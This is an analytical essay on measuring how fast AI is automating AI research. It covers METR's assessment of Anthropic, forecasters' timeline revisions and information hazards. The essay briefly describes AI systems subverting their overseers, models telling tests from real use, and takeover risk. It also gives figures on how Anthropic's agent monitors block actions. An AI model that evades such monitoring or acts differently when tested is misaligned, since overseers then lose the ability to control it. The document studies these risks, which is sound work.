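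A win rate above 50% does not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's staff, because the researchers chose only moments when the human had gone wrong. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, though with 129 cases each win rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A judge from the same family as the models tested might also prefer their style of reasoning. Anthropic reasonably calls the result an early signal.

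The evidence is stronger where the goal is fixed. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

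Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic created to track the overall trend. The index rates work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with full AI autonomy. AI "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level instruction, while people oversee it. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the model research and development that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of that work, and it had not reached full autonomy in any area.

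When Claude leads, a person still gives the instruction and checks the result, so the 26% is not the share of research that would continue without people. This human involvement fits what METR heard in its interviews, that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. In ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish describes METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

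A rough calculation shows how the index relates to uplift. Suppose the shares represent working time before AI, and that AI makes the work it leads 20 times as fast, makes another 64% three times as fast, and leaves the last 10% alone. The total time falls to:

0.26/20 + 0.64/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.33

That is an uplift of about 3. Making the 26% instantaneous would barely raise it. But if Claude led 90% of the work at the same twentyfold speed, the uplift would be about 7, even if people still did the remaining 10% at their current speed. These speeds are invented, but they illustrate that a rising index matters mostly through its effect on the work that people and AI now share. A forecaster should watch how quickly Claude comes to lead that work, and whether the part done without AI shrinks.

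Anthropic admits that the index has weaknesses. There is no standard method for rating automation, and a company that uses AI to judge AI's work may get ratings that are too favorable. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be noise alone, but part of it could come from work that was already close to the AL4 line in February and needed only a small improvement to cross it.

### Thresholds set in advance

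Some companies have decided in advance how much acceleration should make them act. This guards against a common failure in which each new result looks only slightly more worrying than the last, so none triggers a response.

80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined the threshold more exactly, as one year's growth in effective compute equal to two years' growth at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was about a thousandfold increase in one year.

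Whether a company has crossed such a line depends on the reference years and the role of AI. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The industry moved faster in that period than in the years just before it, so a doubling of the earlier rate would be easier to reach. A doubling of the total pace might also have causes other than AI. The table uses METR's guess of 80% to calculate AI's contribution in two ways, as an addition to the old pace and relative to the pace Anthropic would have now without AI.

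| Total acceleration | Old pace plus AI's contribution | Pace now, compared with now without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.14 |

If every cause counts, Anthropic reaches its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a total of 2. If only AI's contribution counts, the total has to be 2.25 by the first calculation or about 2.7 by the second. All three totals are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, interprets the policy and the assessment together to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. On METR's central figures, that is true only if the threshold counts all causes or if a total of about 2 is close enough.

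Anthropic's public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less confident in this than before because models had started to reach the top of its most concrete tests, according to Benzinga. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

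METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the acceleration assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to be reached before models become dangerous. Once models cross it, the company should have its precautions ready, even if nothing has gone wrong.

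This was an improvement on the previous round. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. That criticism has proved correct, since Anthropic's research sped up even though Claude did not have full autonomy in any part of it. McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking.

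OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or several months in which a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it judged that the model was below High.

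OpenAI's levels and Anthropic's threshold are therefore far apart. A company whose progress had doubled would reach Anthropic's threshold but still be well short of the fivefold speed that OpenAI treats as Critical, and even the top of METR's range for Anthropic is only threefold. OpenAI's High level could come much earlier than a doubling, because a good assistant may help every researcher without speeding up the company's progress much. The High level is also harder to check, because honest assessors could easily disagree about whether an agent that succeeds at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, as OpenAI's did in October 2026, is as useful as a mid-career engineer. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI told the public it was making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, so OpenAI expects to need its Critical level.

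A numerical threshold is easier to enforce only if someone can measure the number. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, neither Anthropic nor its critics could prove whether the number was above or below two, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A company that acts only once the evidence shows it has crossed the line would have gone on as before in August, while one that acts when it can no longer rule out a crossing would have brought in its precautions. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, because acting a few months too soon does much less harm than acting too late.

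### Figures that companies could report regularly

METR's assessment took eleven weeks and covered one company at one point in time. With regular figures from several companies, observers could see a change of pace as it happened. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, proposes measures for this. They include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people; how researchers divide their time; and incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. The measures are meant to track both the extent of automation and its effects, including whether capabilities advance faster than safety and whether people can still supervise the work.

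The spending share would help resolve the dispute over bottlenecks. If companies spent ever more on running agents and less on staff while progress continued at the same pace, AI labor would be successfully replacing human labor. Records of researchers' time would show where people remain necessary. If researchers moved from writing code to checking it, and checking took up most of their day, human review would be the limit on further acceleration, however good the next model was at coding.

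Anthropic's September figures are a partial example of such reporting. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring system checks each action before the agent carries it out. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in a thousand, and about 50 urgent cases a week go to human reviewers.

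The rate of blocked actions may be low because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses harmful actions, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone. Anthropic could test the monitor by planting harmful actions and counting how many it catches. Reporting that result alongside the rate of blocked actions would make it much easier to judge whether oversight was keeping up.

Anthropic also estimated how much of its research compute goes to safety. In one week of July, the share was about 6% for all AI research and development and about 12% for the part carried out by AI. Anthropic considers both figures conservative, and some safety research depends more on skilled people than on compute. One week is too short to show a trend, but the higher share for AI-driven work is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the company was not automating capabilities research while leaving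 safety to people. If the 12% fell over the following year as the number of agents grew, forecasters should raise their estimate of the risk that safety work falls behind.

RAND, an American policy research organization, found in October 2026 that there was no systematic reporting on the automation of AI research. Anthropic has asked other developers to publish comparable measurements, but a figure such as its 26% can't yet be compared with anything. Another company might count work by hours, tasks, or lines of code, and might call a task "led" by AI under looser conditions. Companies could fix this with little effort by agreeing on a few hundred sample tasks, rating each other's tasks as well as their own, and publishing how often the ratings differ.

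## How forecasters have revised their estimates, and how they should

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026, and within two weeks several well-known forecasters had revised their forecast dates. The AI Futures Project, which revised its dates substantially, has published its forecasts and reasons four times in eleven months, so anyone can check how each kind of evidence changed its estimates.

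### Three updates before METR's assessment

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Eight months later it replaced the model behind the scenario with one that put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had. The new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), extends METR's trend in time horizons until it reaches the horizon that a forecaster thinks an Automated Coder (AC) would need. It then adjusts the date because chips and staff may grow more slowly, AI helps with the research, and each doubling of the horizon may come more easily than the last. Between the AC milestone and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, progress depends mainly on how fast AI systems gain research taste. The group runs the model many times, drawing the inputs from ranges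 its members consider plausible.

Most of the delay came from the redesign, not from new data. The new model assumed that AI would speed up research much less in the years before it could do all the coding. The model gave Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, a date of late 2030 for AC, but he chose mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, had a strong intuition that AC was less than five years away but mostly followed the model.

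| Update | Main new evidence | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model of how AI speeds up research | AC in late 2029 | AC in 2032 |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Coding uplift and company revenue | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

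The last row understates the change in November, because SAR comes after AC. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland did not expect even AC until 2030.

In April the AI Futures Project reacted mainly to METR's newer tests. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the 80% horizon was one hour at the time and a working year is 2,000 hours, a simple extrapolation reaches three years of work after 69 months at the old pace and 50 months at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another six months, so the faster trend accounts for most of the reduction. The lower requirement may also count some evidence twice, since Opus 4.6's results were among the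 data behind the faster trend.

All three updates in 2026 moved the dates earlier. A forecaster who weighs evidence correctly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because the estimate should already include any change they can foresee. A run of revisions in one direction can be a sign of reacting too slowly, but three are weak evidence of this. Three coin flips all land the same way one time in four, and the group's previous revision had moved the dates years later.

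### The August uplift model

By August the group wanted an alternative to time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an AC would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. An AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it grows exponentially:

months to AC = doubling time × log2[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

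Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC:

5 × log2(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

Kokotajlo's inputs are partly judgment. For the present uplift, he treated the 1.04 to 1.2 measured in METR's second developer trial as roughly a lower limit. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain, and Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for research work as a whole. For the doubling time, Kokotajlo compared two of Anthropic's staff estimates, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. But the later estimate was for Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of the company's usual trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for Lifland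 and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

With a doubling time of 3.5 months, AC arrives after 15 months, in November 2027. Raising the uplift required at AC from 21 to 32, the value in the group's full model, delays this by less than four months. Today's uplift has a larger effect, since a starting value of 1.2 moves AC to May 2029 and a starting value of 4 moves it to September 2027. A good measurement of today's uplift would therefore improve this forecast more than further debate about what an AC must be able to do.

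Staff overconfidence can distort the growth rate even if it has not increased, contrary to what Lifland and colleagues argue, because the measure starts so close to 1. If staff always overstated their speed by 10%, the true figures would be 1.14 and 3.64, and the excess over 1 would have grown nineteenfold instead of twelvefold. A constant exaggeration therefore overstates the present level and understates the growth, and these two errors push the date in opposite directions.

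The group also extrapolated time horizons and revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for AC. Its members found this agreement somewhat encouraging, but it should have raised their confidence only a little, because the same people chose the inputs to every method and all three measures rise when the same few models improve.

### The November revision

METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the probability of an effect that large by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's. The 1.7 estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas the group had thought real progress was slower than in the scenario.

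All of the update's authors now expect SAR in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment influenced them most, but they checked it against several methods.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match an AI-driven pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
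| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing effect of each ECI point on research uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes a software explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The group got the earliest date by filtering simulations. Each simulation uses a set of inputs to produce both a pace of progress for November 2026 and a date for SAR. The group kept its existing ranges for the inputs, discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate, and took the median date of the rest. This is a form of Bayesian updating that treats each run as a hypothesis. Fewer than 4% of runs using Kokotajlo's inputs would reach a pace of 1.7.

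Those few runs differ from the rest in AI's research taste as well as in pace. In the typical one, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. They also allow for further acceleration as automation spreads, which the straight-line method leaves out. Both differences make the date earlier. The extrapolation of staff uplift gives the latest date partly because it also ignores further automation, and Lifland and colleagues think its assumption of exponential growth may be too cautious. However, staff may overstate their gains.

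A second filter required AI to have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate by May 2026. Surprisingly, this made the forecast later, because most runs that reached 1.7 had risen even more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. With that rise, the excess over 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. A run that went from 1.05 to 1.7 over the same six months would have doubled its excess every 1.6 months and would reach SAR much sooner. One earlier measurement can therefore rule out the most extreme forecasts, which is a good reason to publish a series of figures and not just the latest one.

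Filtering on 1.7 also treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR's range for the total acceleration was 1.3 to 3. Suppose a forecaster's median for the AI-driven pace had been 1.2, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. If METR's range corresponds to an AI-driven pace of 1.24 to 2.6, and the forecaster treats that as an 80% interval, the combined median is about 1.35. A forecaster with much less confidence in the old model, and so a range twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, would get about 1.5. Moving all the way to 1.7 makes sense only if the forecaster has almost no confidence in the old model or gives extra weight to the evidence METR could not publish.

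### A wrong input or a wrong model

A forecast that fails badly may have had the right structure but a wrong input. Filtering corrects this by keeping the inputs that fit the observation. If the structure is wrong, the surviving runs may have matched the observation for reasons that do not hold in reality, which would make their dates for SAR unreliable.

Lifland and colleagues examined both possibilities and could not reach a strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations is that an AI just short of the AC milestone, which can do nearly all the coding, already provides most of the benefit. A model that assigns most of the benefit to reaching the milestone would then predict too little acceleration beforehand. The mistake would be in the part of the model that the group redesigned in December 2025, when it moved its dates three to five years later. The group's members thought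 the careful redesign was a clear improvement, but it may have made the forecast worse.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of mistake apart by checking something the filter did not use. The surviving runs imply that AI had the research taste of a median researcher in September. *TasteVal* suggests its taste was better than that in small, scored experiments, while the shadow evaluations and METR's own tests suggest it was much worse in open-ended work. If AI's research taste is worse than the runs imply, something else produced the acceleration, and February 2027 is probably too early. The date is also close enough to be a useful test.

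The error could be in METR's estimate, in which case the August model is better than it now seems. Nobody can rule this out yet, because only one company has been measured.

### How other forecasters responded

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the news should have surprised few people. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he writes that forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their own acceleration. He points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below one half and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year.

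The complaint is partly fair. Someone who had accepted the 1.5 had little reason to revise their estimate much after seeing METR's figure of 1.9. But companies have a commercial interest in seeming close to a breakthrough, so an outsider's confirmation adds evidence that the company could not provide itself. Anthropic's public statements were also mixed, since it still put the figure below two in August.

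Greenblatt's error is easier to trace. According to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. In April he had guessed that AI multiplied researchers' output by about 1.55. With labor weighted between one third and 0.55, that uplift speeds up progress by 1.16 to 1.27 times, so his low forecast follows from his low estimate of uplift. If METR is right, Greenblatt may only need to raise that estimate, or assume it grows faster, and can keep his method of converting uplift into progress.

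He had already revised a different estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about twenty times as long, and he thought more than a hundred times was plausible. He put horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of those on METR's tasks. He took the larger-than-expected gap on easily checked tasks as evidence that AI was both more advanced and improving faster than he had thought.

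Naam reads the company data very differently from Greenblatt. He calculates that AI achieves an 80% success rate on real research tasks only up to about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The METR-style horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam and Greenblatt disagree partly because they use different success rates, and partly because Naam compares his figures with an inferred horizon instead of a measured one. Naam also cites Imas and Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic but not in experiment compute, so Imas and Garicano could still be partly right.

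Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, calls it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra estimates that AI must now multiply the labor of Anthropic's researchers by perhaps ten to keep up the doubled pace. If each gain in capability raises that number further, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. It is naive because it assumes that the loop is above the threshold in growth models, which one year at a faster pace does not establish.

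On January 14, Cotra publicly gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. This was still below her median, but with ten months left, the horizon would reach 32 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every seven months, and 68 if it doubled every four. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Giving percentiles was useful because anyone could see how far off her original forecast was likely to be. However, a forecaster risks choosing a measure that may fail before the deadline, as METR came to regard its readings above 16 hours as unreliable.

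Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) describes a high risk that AI systems take over within three years, leaving people powerless to stop them. He adds that every figure is somebody's opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past events from which to calculate the risk. In *Paul Christiano*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and put the risk of a takeover in that time nearer to 10% than to 1%.

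His case for rapid progress relies partly on mathematics, where AI produced many results in the autumn. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his suggestion that the same could happen in machine learning, which he considers similar but messier and more limited by computing power. That limit is the weak point of the comparison, because it could make progress much slower in machine learning than in mathematics.

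These reactions are weaker evidence than the same number of separate studies would be, because they aren't fully independent. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments on her article, and most of the revisions rely on one report about one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people raising these alarms as a small world and reports that most of them still think extreme risks are more likely in a few years than in a few months. It also quotes a skeptic who says METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra herself wants far more concrete evidence.

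### When the same data push people apart

Many researchers were worried well before the 2026 results. In a study published in March 2026, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They largely agreed that AI would go from assisting with research to doing it, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. With only 25 interviews, this difference is only suggestive. It could come from better information inside the companies, or from the kind of people who choose to work there.

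Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in January 2026 that new data may not settle such disagreements, because people with different assumptions can fit the same data into their own views. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of a runaway loop at 20%, then learn that AI wrote nearly all of a company's code last year. One thinks this result had a 60% chance if a runaway loop is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The other thinks companies where the loop is about to fade would automate coding just as eagerly, and puts the chances at 40% if a runaway loop is coming and 50% if it isn't. If both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the first forecaster's estimate rises to 43% and the second's falls to 17%.

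More data of the same kind would only widen the gap between the two forecasters. They would do better to look for a result whose probabilities they agree on, such as the outcome of a trial with a fixed stock of chips, and to write those probabilities down in advance. Forecasters often skip this step. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had been more precise and included intermediate predictions. With those, observers could have judged in 2026 whether the forecast was on course.

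### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster gives odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, that a fully automated research loop would keep speeding up. The forecaster will soon learn whether the pace of progress at one company rose again this year. They think a rise has a 60% chance if the loop would keep speeding up and a 20% chance if it wouldn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the pace rises, the odds become 3 to 4, and the estimate goes up to 43%.

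By the same numbers, the forecaster should lower the estimate if the pace does not rise. That result has a 40% chance if the loop can sustain itself and an 80% chance otherwise, so the ratio is one half and the estimate falls from 20% to 11%. The two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, average exactly 20%. Anyone who plans to become more worried after a rise, but not less worried without one, has made an error that will push the estimate up regardless of the facts. Forecasters can catch this error by writing down both responses in advance.

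Now suppose a second report arrives in which the company's staff say that AI has made them much more productive. Taken alone, this report also has a ratio of 3, so a forecaster who multiplies again gets odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. But if the people who measured the pace had already relied on the staff survey, the second report adds almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 43%. The forecaster should compare how probable the second report is under each hypothesis, given the first report. If that ratio is 1.2, the estimate rises to 47%. METR saw Anthropic's staff surveys before judging how much of the acceleration was due to AI, so forecasters who treat the surveys and METR's assessment as independent evidence are double counting.

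Measurement error shrinks the ratio too. Suppose the company's index is wrong one time in five, showing a rise when there was none or missing a real one. The chance of seeing a rise is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% if the loop can sustain itself, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% if it can't. The ratio drops from 3 to 1.75, and the estimate rises only to 30%. With this error rate, no result could have a ratio above 4, even one that would be certain under one hypothesis and impossible under the other. Making a noisy index more accurate can therefore help more than using it to measure a more dramatic result.

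Selective publication can weaken evidence just as much. Suppose a company runs five independent tests and announces only impressive results. Each test has a 60% chance of an impressive result if the loop can sustain itself and a 20% chance if it can't. The chance of at least one impressive result is then 99% if the loop can sustain itself and 67% if it can't, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 instead of 3, and the estimate should rise to 27%. If the company had named the test beforehand, the full ratio would apply. Companies may also keep quiet about their strongest internal models, so a lack of announcements is not good evidence that nothing has happened.

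METR's assessment suffers less from this problem than a press release would, because METR chose what to examine and wrote its conclusions before the redactions. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell how much it depended on METR's choice of interpretation, so they should use a smaller ratio than METR's own staff would.

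Forecasters should also discount failures by older models. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that today's best model can or cannot do open-ended research. The model might have a 20% chance of failing a good test if it has the ability and a 98% chance if it doesn't, so a failure would lower the forecaster's estimate that it has the ability from 50% to 17%. If the model that failed was a year older, the chance of failure might be 70% even if today's model has the ability, because the ability could have appeared since. The estimate would then fall only to 42%. Successes remain informative for much longer, since a new model can usually do what its predecessor did. The discount now applies to both the first developer trial and the shadow evaluations, but less to the shadow evaluations because newer models have failed at similar work.

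### Results that would change an estimate

The ratios in the table are rough judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably double or halve them.

| Possible result | Answer it bears on | Effect on the risk estimate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind reviewers rate agents' work on 20 open-ended questions as highly as people's | AI can do the research | Raises it | 5 |
| In the same review, agents drop good ideas early and people do not | AI can do the research | Lowers it | 1/3 |
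| Efficiency on *TasteVal* doubles again within three months | AI can do the research | Hardly changes it, because the trend predicts this | 1.1 |
| Teams randomly assigned AI improve models twice as fast on equal computing power | AI speeds up progress | Raises it | 8 |
| Anthropic's staff report a 24-fold uplift in an informal poll | AI speeds up progress | Raises it slightly | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's models gain 40 index points in a year, with no faster growth in chips | The speed-up sustains itself | Raises it | 4 |
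| Teams with a tenth of the usual experiment compute keep half their speed | The speed-up sustains itself | Raises it | 2 |
| After five generations, AI agents improve a common starting system no better than the original agent did | The speed-up sustains itself | Lowers it | 1/2 |
| A monitor catches nearly all the harmful actions that outsiders plant among a company's agents | Safety work falls behind | Lowers it | 1/2 |

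Each ratio applies to one of the table's four answers, not to the total risk. Suppose a forecaster gives those answers 90%, 80%, 30% and 50%, in that order, for a total risk of 11%. The blind review has a ratio of 5 but raises the 90% only to 98% and the total to 12%. A 40-point gain has a smaller ratio, 4, but raises the 30% to 63% and the total to 23%. The monitor result alone lowers the 50% to 33% and the total to 7%.

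## When describing a test could cause harm

Some of these results would be as useful to AI developers as to forecasters. If reviewers found that agents fail at open-ended research because they drop good ideas too early, forecasters would lower their estimates of the risk, and AI companies would know what to fix. Some people who worry about AI risk therefore think measuring AI systems and publishing the results may do more harm than good.

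### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the general problem an information hazard, which he defined as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Harmful information can take several forms. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In a self-improvement test, these would be the tasks, the scoring program and the records of successful runs. An idea hazard is a general idea that can cause harm even without details. The idea of a fission bomb was enough to set capable physicists to work, and the idea that agents lack only one particular ability might do the same for AI developers. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Thousands of papers describe ways to improve AI systems, so a respected evaluator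 who singled out one of them could save developers a long search.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it rather than keep the information secret, because ignorance has dangers of its own. Clumsy suppression can also backfire. Peter Wright's rather dull memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

### How publication could help developers

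A test may reveal a missing ability. Suppose a company knows of ten weaknesses in its research agents but not which one is holding them back, and each takes three months to fix. If it works through them in random order, it will fix the right one after 16.5 months on average. An outside study that identified the weakness would cut this to three months. The study would save no time for a company rich enough to work on all ten at once, but the company could move the nine teams working on the other weaknesses to other work.

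Developers can also train on the tasks. A test with automatic scoring can be used for reinforcement learning with little change, because the scoring program supplies the reward. Even a company that does not train on a public test can use it to guide its work. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) tracks scores on PostTrainBench, a public test of how well agents can improve an existing language model. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best score was 23.2%. By August the startup Intology, which aims to automate research and development, had reached 44.7% with its own software and Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 34.1% without that software, so the better model and the software each account for about half of the rise. Nobody knows how much of this progress would have happened without the test, since companies already had good reasons to automate the work.

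A positive result can show that a method works, even if the announcement doesn't explain how. Suppose a manager thinks a new method has a 10% chance of success. Trying it would cost $20 million, and success would be worth $100 million, so the expected return is $10 million and the manager turns it down. When a rival announces success, the manager raises the chance to 60%. The expected return is now $60 million, so the manager approves it.

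A result can also make rivals hurry. If a company hears that agents do most of a competitor's research, it may cut its own safety testing to keep up. Removing technical details does not prevent this harm, because the main finding is enough to cause it.

Companies also keep secrets to protect their profits, and the same paragraph of a report might be both commercially valuable and dangerous. But a company that hides a method while using it at full speed is protecting its lead. The secrecy may slow its rivals without slowing its own work. Evaluators keep answers private so that models cannot memorize them. They can still publish the scores and a sample task, as TasteVal did, and release everything once they retire the test.

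### The case for openness

In July 2023, Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that evaluators should publish much more, including their tasks, the results of particular agents, and discussions of what the agents did well and badly. He would even accept publishing small improvements in agent design if they were hard to separate from the results. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals, which later became METR.

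Christiano's main reason for sharing was that people make worse decisions when they underestimate AI. A company that does not know how capable its model is will spend too little on protecting it from theft. A cautious company may wrongly assume that its model can't distinguish a test from real use, and so trust precautions that do not work. Governments act on dangerous abilities only when they know about them. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

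He considered that downside small because outsiders would learn more than developers. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, and those most eager to build bigger models were already pushing so hard that extra enthusiasm would add little.

He also argued that faster progress on agents would be partly offset by slower progress later, because developers who found the easy improvements early would have fewer left to find. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day in 2023 would slow it by half a day later. A day of delay would be about twice as useful by then, since safety researchers would have more dangerous systems to study. On these figures, the benefit of the later delay would cancel out the harm of the earlier speedup.

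This part of the argument is much weaker today. Christiano noted that the later slowdown is smaller, or even negative, in areas where investment is already high, and AI companies now spend heavily on agents. We have arguably also reached the later period in which each day would be more valuable. The case for openness now has to depend on openness leading to better decisions. In the comments on the post, Christiano called this probably the more important part.

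Another commenter there thought the harm depends mainly on what people would try without the test. An evaluator who carefully tries out something that users are about to build anyway does little harm, but building a better version than anyone would have attempted might do a good deal. Another worried that companies would compete for the top score, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. A further commenter pointed out that secrecy also has a downside for safety, because safety researchers may be unprepared for developments that capabilities researchers discuss freely.

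### The case for withholding

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, had chosen the opposite default. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explains that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

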